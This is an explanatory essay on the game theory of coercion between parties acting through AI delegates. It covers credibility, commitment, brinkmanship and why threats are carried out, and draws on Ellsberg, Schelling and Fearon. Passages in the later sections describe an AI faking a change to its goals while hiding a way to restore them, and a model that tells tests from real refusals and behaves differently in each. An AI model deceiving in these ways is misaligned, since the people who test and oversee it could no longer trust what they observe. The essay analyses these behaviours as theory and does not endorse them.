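# Threats between parties that act through AI: credibility, reporting and wasted utility

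## What makes a situation coercive, and what does it mean for AI to stand between the parties?

Coercion is the use of threats to influence what someone else chooses. A kidnapper who demands a ransom is using coercion, and so is a government that threatens sanctions unless its neighbour changes a law. One party, the *threatener*, can harm another, the *target*, but would also lose something by doing so. It threatens that harm to get something from the target. If the target gives in, money or power passes to the threatener. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, both end up worse off than before. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has covered such situations since the 1950s. Software now makes decisions for people and organisations, so an AI may make a demand, receive one, or act as go-between in the dispute.

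### A demand for 40

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI agent that acts for them. Alice's agent demands 40 from Bob's agent. If Bob's agent refuses, Alice's agent can spend 20 to cause Bob a loss of 100, say by flooding his online shop with traffic until it goes down. There are three possible outcomes.

| Ending | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
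| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −20 | −100 | −120 |

Alice and Bob are the *players*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*, which measure how much each player values an ending, in units of utility, counting everything that player cares about. It is easy to misjudge what a player cares about. The tutorial *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of a cornered assailant who would rather fight to the death than go to jail. Anyone who assumed that the assailant preferred jail to death would be analysing a different game. Similarly, if Alice wanted a reputation for ruthlessness, the attack might lower her utility by less than 20, or even raise it.

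A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Going from the third ending to either of the others is a Pareto improvement, but going from the second to the first is not, since Alice gains exactly what Bob loses. The example also assumes that utility is *transferable*, meaning that each unit Bob pays is a unit Alice gains, so it makes sense to add their payoffs. Paying moves 40 units from Bob to Alice, while carrying out the threat destroys 120. Those 120 units are the *wasted utility*, the difference between the best total the parties could have reached and the total they did reach.

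"Wasted utility" is a descriptive label with no theory of its own. It is close to what economists call the inefficiency of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "conflict" in a similar way, for any outcome between parties with partly clashing interests that leaves a Pareto improvement available. Neither measure captures successful extortion. If Bob pays, nothing is wasted and no "conflict" has occurred, yet Bob is 40 worse off for having met Alice. The table also omits what Alice spent on the means of attack and what Bob spent on defences. In many disputes the payoffs have no common unit, so one can only ask how far the parties ended up from outcomes that both would have preferred.

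### Ellsberg's table

The example goes back to a lecture that Daniel Ellsberg, later an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave on 10 March 1959. The printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), treats blackmail and deterrence as one activity and represents it with a two-by-two game in which the victim can comply or resist and the threatener can accept or punish. Filling in his table with the numbers above requires a fourth ending, in which Alice attacks even though Bob has paid. That would leave her with 40 − 20 = 20 and him with −40 − 100 = −140. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

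| | Alice accepts | Alice punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob complies** | 40, −40 | 20, −140 |
| **Bob resists** | 0, 0 | −20, −100 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. The only one in this table is for Alice to accept and Bob to resist. Alice does better by accepting whatever Bob does (40 against 20 if he complies, 0 against −20 if he resists), and if she accepts, Bob should resist. In theory, then, the extortion fails. Ellsberg described threats as having a built-in implausibility, because carrying one out leaves the threatener worse off and so the victim has reason to doubt it.

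A *commitment* is a step that binds a party's later choice, so that the party will act as announced even if it would then prefer not to. Suppose Alice can visibly bind her agent to attack if and only if Bob refuses. Bob now loses 40 if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so he pays. Most of the theory of threats concerns whether and how the threatener can convince the target that it will act as announced.

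Some models of coercion leave this difficulty out. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models the dispute over Greenland as a game in which the United States applies pressure or offers partnership, while Denmark accepts or resists. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising), the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts, with payoffs of 3 and 1 respectively. Coercion succeeds in this model because the United States does better by applying pressure however Denmark responds. Alice, by contrast, would lose 20 by attacking Bob and gain nothing.

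One can use such a table without looking for an equilibrium. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, drew up a similar table for nuclear war, in which each superpower can "wait" or "strike", but expressly declined to define a game from it. He treated it as two separate decision problems, in which each government weights its own payoffs by the probability it assigns to a strike by the other. Bob can likewise estimate how likely Alice is to attack and compare that estimate with the probability above which paying is the better bet. Ellsberg called the corresponding threshold in his problem the "critical risk".

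### The comparison with Chicken

Writers on blackmail often compare it to Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Slantchev (2014) models an international crisis the same way in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*. Each of two states can escalate or back down. If both back down, each gets 0. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5. There are two equilibria in which one side escalates and the other backs down, and a third in which each escalates with probability 1/5. In the third, both escalate one time in twenty-five, and each side's average payoff is −0.2. If one state can first remove its own option of backing down, its rival backs down and it gets 1.

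The likeness to blackmail is easier to see if both players fix their policies in advance. Alice either commits her agent to making the demand and punishing refusal, or leaves Bob alone. Bob sets his agent either to pay or to refuse.

| | Bob's agent pays if threatened | Bob's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice binds her agent to threaten** | 40, −40 | −20, −100 |
| **Alice leaves Bob alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

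As in the game of Chicken, Alice gets her way if Bob yields, both do worst if neither yields, and whoever first makes a commitment that the other can see has an advantage.

But only Alice threatens. A driver who keeps straight on while the other swerves wins something, whereas in the bottom row, where Alice leaves Bob alone, Bob only keeps what he had, even if he is firm. As a result, no equilibrium of the blackmail table includes a wasteful attack, because Bob's best policy is to pay if there is any chance that Alice threatens. In Slantchev's crisis, by contrast, two players who randomise sensibly will sometimes collide. If blackmail threats are carried out, the cause must be something the table leaves out, such as a mistake about the other side's payoffs or commitments.

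The order of moves also differs. In Chicken, the crash follows at once from both drivers' choices. In blackmail, Alice has another decision to make after Bob refuses, and by then carrying out the attack can only hurt her. Reinhard Selten's 1976 kidnapping game has the same order. According to *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017), the kidnapper first decides whether to go ahead, the family then makes an offer, and the kidnapper either accepts it and releases the hostage or executes the hostage. Selten had to assume that the threat of execution was somewhat credible, even though the kidnapper could not gain by carrying it out. Chicken is therefore a fair model of a contest between two advance commitments, but a poor one of what happens when someone makes a threat without a commitment and is refused.

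### Threats, warnings, offers and promises

The word "blackmail" once meant the tribute that people on the English side of the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. Hardin (1993), in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, points out that this tribute could be payment for a service, if the chieftains kept other marauders away, or extortion, if they were selling protection from their own raids. The farmer hands over the same cattle in either case, but the cases differ in what would have happened to the farmer if the chieftains had never turned up.

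The standard definitions all depend on some such *baseline*. For Slantchev, a threat is a pledge to impose costs if the other side acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. Those costs and benefits have to be measured against something. The maker of a promise has to carry it out when it succeeds, whereas the maker of a threat has to carry it out when it fails. Alice loses her 20 only if Bob refuses, so a threatener who expects the target to give in expects to lose almost nothing by threatening. An *offer* proposes an exchange that would leave the other party better off than the baseline. A *warning* tells the other party about something the speaker would do anyway, for their own reasons.

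Whether a deal counts as a gain or a loss for Bob depends on the baseline, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose Alice has been hosting Bob's online shop for free. Hosting costs her 20, and Bob would lose 100 if she stopped. Tired of the expense, she tells him that she will switch the machine off, which is a warning. She then adds that she would keep it running for 40, which is an offer. Compared with the shop going offline, the deal leaves Alice 20 better off and Bob 60 better off. Compared with free hosting forever, it leaves Alice 40 better off and Bob 40 worse off, as in the first line of the original table. The only difference between the two stories is that if Bob refuses, Alice saves 20 by following through as the host, whereas following through as the attacker costs her 20.

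Now suppose the host would have kept the machine on because her other customers depend on it. Switching it off would then hurt her too, and the same sentence at the same price would be a threat.

Extortion can also look like a bargain if the baseline is the attack. When Bob pays 40 to avoid it, Alice moves from −20 to 40 and Bob from −100 to −40, so each gains 60, an even split of the 120 that the attack would have destroyed. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how such threats might be made less attractive, treats extortion and bargaining over gains from trade as equivalent in their payoffs. It distinguishes them by a "default option", and suggests as one possible definition whatever a party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to make one side worse off. The essay acknowledges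 that this is rough. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would count as extortion of a pure egoist, who by default helps nobody, yet most people have reason to want such a law.

Legal scholars have tried to distinguish coercion from bargaining by asking what people are entitled to do. Berman, in a handbook on the philosophy of criminal law, starts from the rule that one may ordinarily threaten what one may do. Threatening a permissible act is therefore bargaining, while threatening an impermissible one is extortion. Two cases don't fit this rule. Nuclear deterrence may be a permissible threat of an impermissible act, and blackmail, in Berman's sense, is an impermissible threat of a permissible one. In *Blackmail*, an economic analysis of the law, Ginsburg and Shechtman note that a key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless her wages go up, even when her employer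 is most vulnerable, and that legal scholars have struggled to explain how blackmail differs from this.

Moral and strategic classifications serve different purposes, and Hardin is right that morally very different transactions can have the same strategic form. The useful baseline for analyzing waste is the predictive one, which is what the threatener would have done if there had been nothing to demand. A *threat* is then an announcement that, unless the target meets a demand, one will do something that harms the target and leaves oneself worse off. This definition excludes some of what newspapers call blackmail. Someone who holds an embarrassing secret and has a paying buyer for it loses nothing by publishing, so their demand for hush money, however ugly, is closer to an offer.

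The predictive baseline has its own weakness, because a party can move it. Slantchev advises anyone who wants to compel an opponent to make the status quo unpleasant first, so that relief looks like a reward. Criminals do this when they encrypt a company's files and then sell the key. If the baseline is set just after the encryption, they are offering a service. The baseline therefore has to be set before the threatener's first move, but in a long quarrel the parties will rarely agree on when that was.

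### Delegates and mediators

AI can play two roles in such a situation. A *delegate* decides for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests are at stake. The agents in the example are delegates because they make the choices, while Alice and Bob receive the payoffs. A *mediator* receives information from several parties and proposes or imposes an outcome.

Delegating a threat is an old tactic, and it can be useful because the delegate may be less reluctant than the principal to carry the threat out. Slantchev notes that a civilian government might give its military control of nuclear weapons because officers would hesitate less to use them. Full automation goes further, since it leaves nobody who could back down. Slantchev's example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter because the Soviets have not told the Americans that it exists. He also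 gives the standing objection to such machines, that no one can intervene when one of them errs.

AI delegates could change the game in several ways at once, including its speed and scale. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI might help to resolve conflicts, but they observe that the selfish motives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to adopt AI for advantage, and that delegation could make conflict emerge faster and more widely. They expect extortion to include threats against people, such as releasing private information gathered by AI surveillance, and threats against the AI systems that act for them, such as a hack that cuts a system's resources. If offensive cyber capabilities grow faster than defensive ones, they argue, this kind of coercion could require fewer resources and become more common and perhaps harder to detect. In the example, Alice's 20 shrinks while Bob's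 100 stays the same. They infer these likely uses from AI's capabilities, not from a count of incidents.

Outsiders may also be able to inspect a delegate's decision rule. Bob cannot look into Alice's mind, but he might be able to read or test the program that acts for her. Inspection strengthens whatever commitments either side has made, so it can help the target or the threatener. A threatener who can see that Bob's agent never pays has no reason to threaten it. But a threatener can also verifiably commit to following through, and a target who foresees this pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly, and finds this second outcome just as plausible as the first. Hammond and colleagues likewise remark that the power to commit can serve a threat or a defence against threats. All this assumes a rule that someone can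 read, which is realistic for a short program and much less so for a large language model.

The number of interactions also matters. Developers can copy software easily, and Hammond and colleagues note that one costly training run may serve millions of instances. A human target who gives in already stands to lose more than the sum demanded, because giving in encourages others to try. If thousands of principals use the same delegate, a threatener who learns that one copy gives in has learned something about all of them. A reputation for refusing could spread in the same way.

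Hammond and colleagues list mediation among the ways AI might reduce conflict, along with searching a wider range of possible settlements and monitoring agreements. Each side might also tell a mediator in confidence what it would not tell the other, and the mediator could apply one published rule to many disputes. But before it can propose anything to Alice and Bob, it needs a *disagreement point*, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. If it takes the attack as that point, a payment of 40 gives each side a gain of 60 and looks fair. If it assumes that Alice would walk away, there is nothing to settle, and Bob owes her nothing.

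## When is a threat believed?

Once Bob's agent has refused to pay, attacking would leave Alice 20 worse off and gain her nothing, so Bob can expect her not to attack and has no reason to pay. Yet people do pay ransoms, and governments do give in to ultimatums that would hurt both sides if carried out.

### Working backwards from the refusal

Game theorists call Bob's reasoning *backward induction*. It means working out what the player with the last decision would choose, then taking that choice as given when analyzing the decision before it. Alice moves last, and she does better by not attacking, whether or not Bob has paid. Bob therefore loses 40 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he refuses.

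A Nash equilibrium does not have to meet this standard. Suppose Alice plans to attack only if Bob refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Neither gains by changing plans alone. Bob would lose 100 instead of 40 if he refused, and Alice already collects 40 without having to attack. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an attack that Alice would not launch if Bob actually refused. Reinhard Selten, whose kidnapping game raised the same difficulty, excluded such cases by looking at each *subgame*, the rest of the game from some decision onwards. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, the players' plans are in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. Alice's plan fails this test in the subgame after Bob refuses, because attacking would leave her worse off than not attacking.

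The argument assumes that Bob knows Alice's payoffs, that the outcome of this quarrel affects nothing else, and that Alice can still choose whether to carry out her threat when the time comes. It also predicts people's behavior poorly. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and another either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments, people often reject small shares, although any share is better than none. Some people will pay to punish others, and Bob may not know whether Alice is one of them.

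### How much belief is enough?

A threat can work even if Bob isn't certain that Alice will carry it out. If Alice attacks after a refusal with probability *p*, Bob loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 40 by paying, so he does better to pay if *p* is above 40/100, or 0.4. This threshold is his *critical risk*, which in general equals the demand divided by the harm. As Ellsberg put it, the threatener only has to make the threat sufficiently plausible.

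The formula assumes that Alice leaves Bob alone once he has paid. If she attacks anyway with probability *q*, his expected loss from paying is 40 + 100*q*, and he should pay only if *p* − *q* is above 0.4. If she attacks half the time whatever he does, he has no reason to pay, even if he is afraid of her.

The 20 that Alice would lose by carrying out her threat matters to Bob only as a reason to doubt her. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a driver who threatens to smash someone's old car with his new one. The driver would lose more than the victim, but the threat can work if the victim believes it. Schelling adds that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. If Alice threatened a harm of 1,000 to get the same 40, Bob's critical risk would fall to 0.04, so the larger threat would work better unless Bob thought she was less than a tenth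 as likely to carry it out as the smaller one.

Philosophers call the extreme case *Pascal's mugging*. Someone demands a small sum and threatens an astronomical harm that they almost certainly cannot inflict. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AI that maximises expected utility might give in even if the probability of the harm were as low as one in a trillion. At that probability, the threatened harm would have to be at least 40 trillion to justify meeting a demand of 40.

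Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. The first two change what the threatener will do after a refusal, while the last two change only what the victim can infer. Schelling remarks that a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

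### Changing what happens after a refusal

Schelling's main idea is that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, and he can prove this by showing the seller the bet.

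Alice could do something similar by depositing 25 with a third party, who keeps the money if Bob refuses and she fails to attack. After a refusal, attacking would cost her 20 and holding back would cost her 25, so she would attack. Bob would see this and pay, and she would get her deposit back.

But Schelling also points out a weakness in such contracts. If Alice attacks, the third party gets nothing, so it should be willing to release her from the deal for a small fee. Alice would pay 1 to save 20, and Bob would contribute even more. If Bob expects this, the deposit won't make him believe the threat. The contract works only if Alice and Bob can't contact the third party, or if its reputation for never renegotiating is worth more to it than the fee.

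Vague terms also make a threat harder to believe. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to avoid its being carried out, although they may disagree about how. If the terms leave room for judgement, the target can expect the threatener to use it to back out. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling thought the plan was implausible because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had lost any aid. A credible threat therefore needs a trigger and a punishment that both sides can observe, even if that makes the terms somewhat arbitrary.

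*Delegation* can make a threat believable if the principal gives an agent instructions that nobody can change in time, or hires an agent with different incentives. Schelling's example of different incentives is a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Alice could hire someone whose pay depended on carrying out the attack and who would lose nothing by it.

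*Reputation* can make it worthwhile for Alice to attack Bob. The attack costs her 20, but she gains overall if it makes one later target more than 50 percentage points likelier to pay her 40. With hundreds of targets, a much smaller effect on each would be enough. Later targets have to learn both what she demanded and how it ended, so secrecy weakens this source of credibility. Reputation also fails, by backward induction, if everyone knows which target will be last. That target has no reason to believe her, so she has no reputation to protect when she deals with the one before, and so on back to Bob. This problem does not arise if the list of targets has no known end.

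### Small steps and growing risks

A threatener with only one target can divide a threat into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out each one protects the credibility of the rest. Schelling considers a donor who threatens to end foreign aid. The recipient may not believe the threat, because the break would be so painful for both sides. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and a recipient who doubts it can learn from the first few cuts. A punishment can also grow with time, as when a landlord shuts off the utilities instead of threatening to evict the tenants by force.

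Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, turned this idea into a model. An aggressor demands a continuous stream of payments and can start a war that would hurt both sides. If all-out war is its only weapon, it gets nothing, however long the relationship might last. Each time the victim stops paying, the aggressor is in Alice's original position, and war would also end any hope of future payments. Schwarz and Sonin then model *brinkmanship* by giving the aggressor a second weapon, an action that both sides can see and that leads to war only with some probability.

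In the example, suppose Alice demands 40 in instalments of 1. Whenever Bob misses one, she can take an action that has a 10 per cent risk of setting off the full attack. If she lets the missed payment pass, Bob concludes that he can stop paying, and she gets nothing more. If she takes the risk and he resumes paying, she can expect roughly 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34, so she takes it. Skipping one instalment would therefore save Bob 1 but raise his expected loss from 40 to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 39 = 45.1, so he keeps paying and the attack never happens.

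With smaller instalments, Alice could demand almost the full 100. Schwarz and Sonin proved that an aggressor can extract nearly everything the victim would lose in a war, provided the aggressor would rather run the risk and keep receiving payments than lose them. But they also found many other equilibria, including some in which the aggressor periodically runs the risk. There can also be an equilibrium in which Bob never pays and Alice never takes a risk. The theorem shows that a divisible threat can succeed without any binding commitment, but not that it will.

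Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. Both countries would have considered him a traitor if he had published them all, so the king did not take his demands seriously at first. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few short extracts and hints of more, and France granted him an allowance and let him stay. One case chosen as an illustration is weak evidence for the model, but it shows what a divisible threat looks like. Many digital harms are just as easy to divide. Alice's agent could take Bob's shop offline for a minute at a time, and a data thief can release one file a day.

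### Promises and threats in one rule

Alice can give her agent one of four rules, and committing to attack is not enough. The table shows what Bob would do under each rule if Alice could fully commit to it.

| Alice's rule | Bob's payoff if he pays | Bob's payoff if he refuses | Bob's choice | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | −40 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| Always attack | −140 | −100 | Refuse | −20 |
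| Attack only if Bob pays | −140 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| Attack only if Bob refuses | −40 | −100 | Pay | 40 |

Only the last rule makes money, because it combines a threat to attack after a refusal with a promise not to attack after a payment. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies such *conditional commitments* in general. It defines an *extortion* as a set of commitments in which each player, in a fixed order, makes the best commitment available given those already made. It also gives a simple way to find one for two players. The player who commits first picks the outcome they like best, promises to do their part in it, and threatens to answer any other choice with the response that hurts the opponent most. If the opponent would still rather deviate, the first player tries again with their next-best outcome. In Alice's case the first attempt succeeds, since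 Bob prefers losing 40 to losing 100.

In a two-player game with conditional commitments, a player provably never does worse by committing first than by committing second. With three players, a player can do worse by committing first. In one example, two allies with identical payoffs face a third player. If the ally who cannot hurt the third player commits first, the third player can threaten the other ally, and the allies get 1 each. If the other ally commits first, the allies get 2 each.

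Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that every game has at least one extortion whose outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. If an extortion leaves room for such an improvement, the players can keep all their threats and promise the better outcome instead. Extortion by itself therefore doesn't have to waste utility. But the theorem assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and that the players make them in a known order. Harrenstein and colleagues fixed the order so that two players could not make contradictory commitments, but real disputants can make them.

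### What AI delegates change

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" were absolutely binding, so that whoever made the first firm offer won. If some people could bind themselves this way and others could not, those who could would have an advantage. He thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations had a simple, universal way to make such commitments. Software might provide one, since Harrenstein and colleagues note that a software agent's specification acts as a commitment if the owner cannot reprogram the agent during a dispute.

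For a short program, Bob could read the rule "attack only if Bob refuses". He would also need to know that this program was the one running, that its output really controlled the attack, and that Alice could not stop or replace it. An emergency switch in Alice's hands would undo the commitment, since she would want to use it as soon as Bob refused. Without such a switch, her program is open to the same objection as a doomsday machine. (Programs that can read each other's code allow further kinds of agreement, which belong with the question of which settlements are stable.)

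An agent might have different goals instead of following a fixed rule. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broad abilities at or above human level, could have reason to change its own utility function to bargain better. It would do so if it expected the change to serve its *original* goals. For this to happen, it would normally have to care how others treated it, and they would have to be able to see at least part of its utility function.

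Suppose Alice's agent changes its own goals so that leaving a refusal unpunished counts as a loss of 25. Attacking loses it only 20, so it now prefers attacking to holding back if Bob refuses. This resembles the deposit with a third party, except that there is nobody to bribe. The agent must actually adopt the new goal, not just behave as if it had it, because Bob decides before any attack and responds to what he can verify about the agent's goals. If he refuses anyway, the agent attacks and loses 20 by its original standards.

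An agent that can rewrite its goals has reason to fake a change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a mechanism that would later restore its old utility function, and that others would look for evidence that is hard to forge. If the agent had changed its goals to back up a threat, the best moment to switch back would be just after the target refused. They also expect reputation to matter less, because an agent that broke its word could win back trust by modifying itself again. Once such modifications are possible, an agent that doesn't make one looks suspicious. By the same logic, if threateners could easily show their agents' code, one who kept it secret would look like a bluffer. Miller and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns hypothetical systems with well-defined utility functions, and they support it with invented cases, not experiments.

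Large language models are much harder to inspect, because no one can reliably tell from the billions of numbers set during training what a model would do after a refusal. Bob could test a copy instead. If it attacked in 15 of 20 independent simulated refusals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of attack would run from about 0.51 to 0.91, entirely above his critical risk. Alice doesn't need to prove that the agent would almost always attack, which would take far more tests.

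The test is only informative if the agent treats a real refusal like a simulated one. Alice would like a model that attacks in tests but holds back when attacking would hurt her, and a model might learn to tell tests from real refusals. Bob also has to trust that Alice will deploy the copy he tested. These problems make a neural network a weak commitment device, but Bob may still take its threats seriously. If he can't predict the agent, he may put the chance of an attack above 0.4 for that reason alone. He may also doubt that paying would stop it. With *p* at 0.75, he should refuse if he thinks the chance of an attack after payment is above 0.35. An opaque agent can therefore frighten Bob and still not get paid, because he doesn't believe it will hold back if he pays.

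Promises need commitment at least as much as threats do. Schelling observes that a company can borrow money because it can be sued, which lets a lender rely on its promise to repay. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. An AI that could verifiably change its goals might be able to bind itself in this way. In the cases Miller and colleagues consider, such a change lets an agent promise a reward, threaten a punishment or refuse blackmail.

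## Why is anything ever wasted, if both sides could settle first?

Workers strike, companies sue each other and governments go to war, even though a simple argument suggests that nobody would ever carry out a threat. If Bob believes Alice's threat, he gives in and she has nothing to punish. If he doesn't believe it, and she can tell, she has no reason to make it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on bargaining (2024) calls strikes, lawsuits and wars "bargaining failures", and notes that in simple models where everyone knows everything, the parties reach agreement.

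### A settlement both sides prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting is costly. Expecting to gain more from a war than they lose doesn't explain it, because the two sides could agree on the expected result and save the cost. In his example, two players have to split $100. Either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

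In general, suppose A would win a war against B with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *a* and *b*, as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + *b* than fight. The gap between these limits, the *bargaining range*, is *a* + *b* wide, so a costlier war leaves more room for a settlement. Alice's attack would cost her 20 and Bob 100, which makes their range 120 wide. Both would prefer any payment from Bob under 100 to the attack. They would also prefer that Alice drop the matter, or even that she pay Bob a little under 20.

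The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the parties can divide the stakes finely. Fearon found three reasons why rational parties might still fight: they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to the settlement, or they cannot divide the stakes. He set aside leaders who miscalculate or let others bear the costs, although he thought both problems mattered. AI delegates could fail in those ways too, but waste is harder to explain when the parties are rational.

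### What Alice doesn't know

Suppose Alice doesn't know how much her attack would hurt Bob. She knows only that his loss is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, while Bob knows the exact figure. Her agent is certain to attack if he refuses, which costs her 20. If she demands *d*, Bob pays when his loss would exceed *d* and refuses otherwise, so he refuses with probability *d*/100. Her expected gain is

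*d* × (1 − *d*/100) − 20 × *d*/100 = 0.8*d* − *d*²/100,

which is highest at *d* = 40. Bob then refuses with probability 0.4. When he refuses, his loss lies between 0 and 40 and averages 20, and Alice loses another 20. The expected waste is 0.4 × (20 + 20) = 16 per threat. Alice gains 16 on average and Bob loses 32.

Alice has good reason to risk this much waste. If she demanded 20, Bob would refuse only a fifth of the time and the waste would fall to 6, but her expected gain would fall to 12. Any demand above zero carries some risk, because Bob might have nothing to lose. Fearon proves a general version of this result for a wide range of probability distributions. If the demanding side loses little enough by fighting, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

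Reducing what Alice loses by attacking has a mixed effect in this example. If she lost nothing, she would demand 50 and Bob would refuse half the time. The waste per threat would fall to 12.5 because it would no longer include her losses, but her expected gain would rise from 16 to 25, so more people would find it worthwhile to make threats.

A bargaining experiment gives some support to the idea that the most profitable demand is often one that the other side rejects. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several large language models and purpose-built agents that update probabilities as they learn. The purpose-built agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. However, those proposals were offers to trade, and refusing a trade doesn't trigger an attack.

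Bob could tell Alice that he would lose only 10 from the attack. But if saying so got him a lower demand, he would say it whatever his real loss was, so she learns nothing from it. Fearon shows that when announcements have no direct effect on either side's payoff, the demanding side makes the same demand whatever the other side announces, unless it chooses among demands at random. In July 1914, German leaders heard that Russia would fight if Austria moved against Serbia, but they knew that Russia had reason to say so whether or not it would fight, and the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

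Costly signals are more informative, since a bluffing party might not be willing to send them. Bob could close his shop for a day to show that he can manage without it. But the closure uses up some of what a settlement would save. Some signals, such as mobilising troops, can also raise the risk of war.

### What Bob would lose by proving it

If Alice could learn from Bob's agent how much the attack would cost him, she would demand slightly less than that and Bob would pay. Nothing would be wasted, but his average loss would rise from 32 to 50. If the attack would cost him 90, he would pay nearly 90 instead of 40. If it would cost him 10, he would save almost nothing by paying nearly 10 instead of losing 10. He therefore has good reason not to let Alice inspect his agent.

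Partial proof works better. Bob, for example, could prove only that his loss is below a certain limit. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who can choose what evidence to show and would rather leave the other side uninformed than reveal everything. It finds that they can do essentially as well as if they had committed beforehand to the best rule for releasing information.

| Bob's loss | What he proves | Alice's best demand | Result |
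|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | It is below 10 | None | Alice leaves him alone |
| 10 to 40 | It is below 40 | 10 | Bob pays |
| Above 40 | Nothing | 40 | Bob pays |

When Bob's loss is below 10, Alice would lose more from attacks than she would gain from any demand. In the other two rows, Bob would refuse too often if she asked for more. Alice now gains 27 on average, Bob loses 27, and no attack takes place. Both do better than when Bob could prove nothing.

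But this outcome depends on how Alice interprets partial proof. Suppose she takes anything short of the exact figure as a sign that Bob would lose nearly 100, and demands that much. He then does slightly better by revealing everything, and his average loss goes back up to 50. *From Design to Disclosure* likewise finds that the ability to show evidence can leave a party worse off in some equilibria. There is another drawback even if the table holds. An Alice who had to spend 20 on preparing her attack would leave Bob alone if he could prove nothing, since she would expect to gain only 16. She would threaten him if she expected 27. (A mediator who asks Bob for the figure has to deal with the same motives for misreporting.)

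Alice, too, may have secrets that she can't reveal without weakening her position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate, because they would not have believed mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Alice has the same problem if her threat relies on a flaw in Bob's software, because once she shows him how she would take down his shop, he can fix the flaw.

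### Promises that nobody enforces

Two sides can agree about everything and still fight if neither can rely on the other to keep a bargain. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

This problem grows with the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example, the prize was $100 and fighting cost each player $20. If whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 20 = $55 to either player. Each would need at least that much to keep the peace, but $100 isn't enough for both. Some splits are still better for both players than war, but at least one player would break any of them.

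Changes in power over time create a similar difficulty. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise that it won't demand more later. Its rival may then attack early because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not because it fears being attacked. A concession can also add to the other side's power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

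Extortion has the same structure when the threatener can repeat the demand. Suppose Alice can attack Bob only once, but can threaten him as often as she likes before then. If Bob expects her to demand 40 three times, he would pay 120 in all, so he does better to refuse at once and lose 100 in the attack. Both would have been better off with one payment of 40 and no attack, but Alice cannot credibly promise to stop there.

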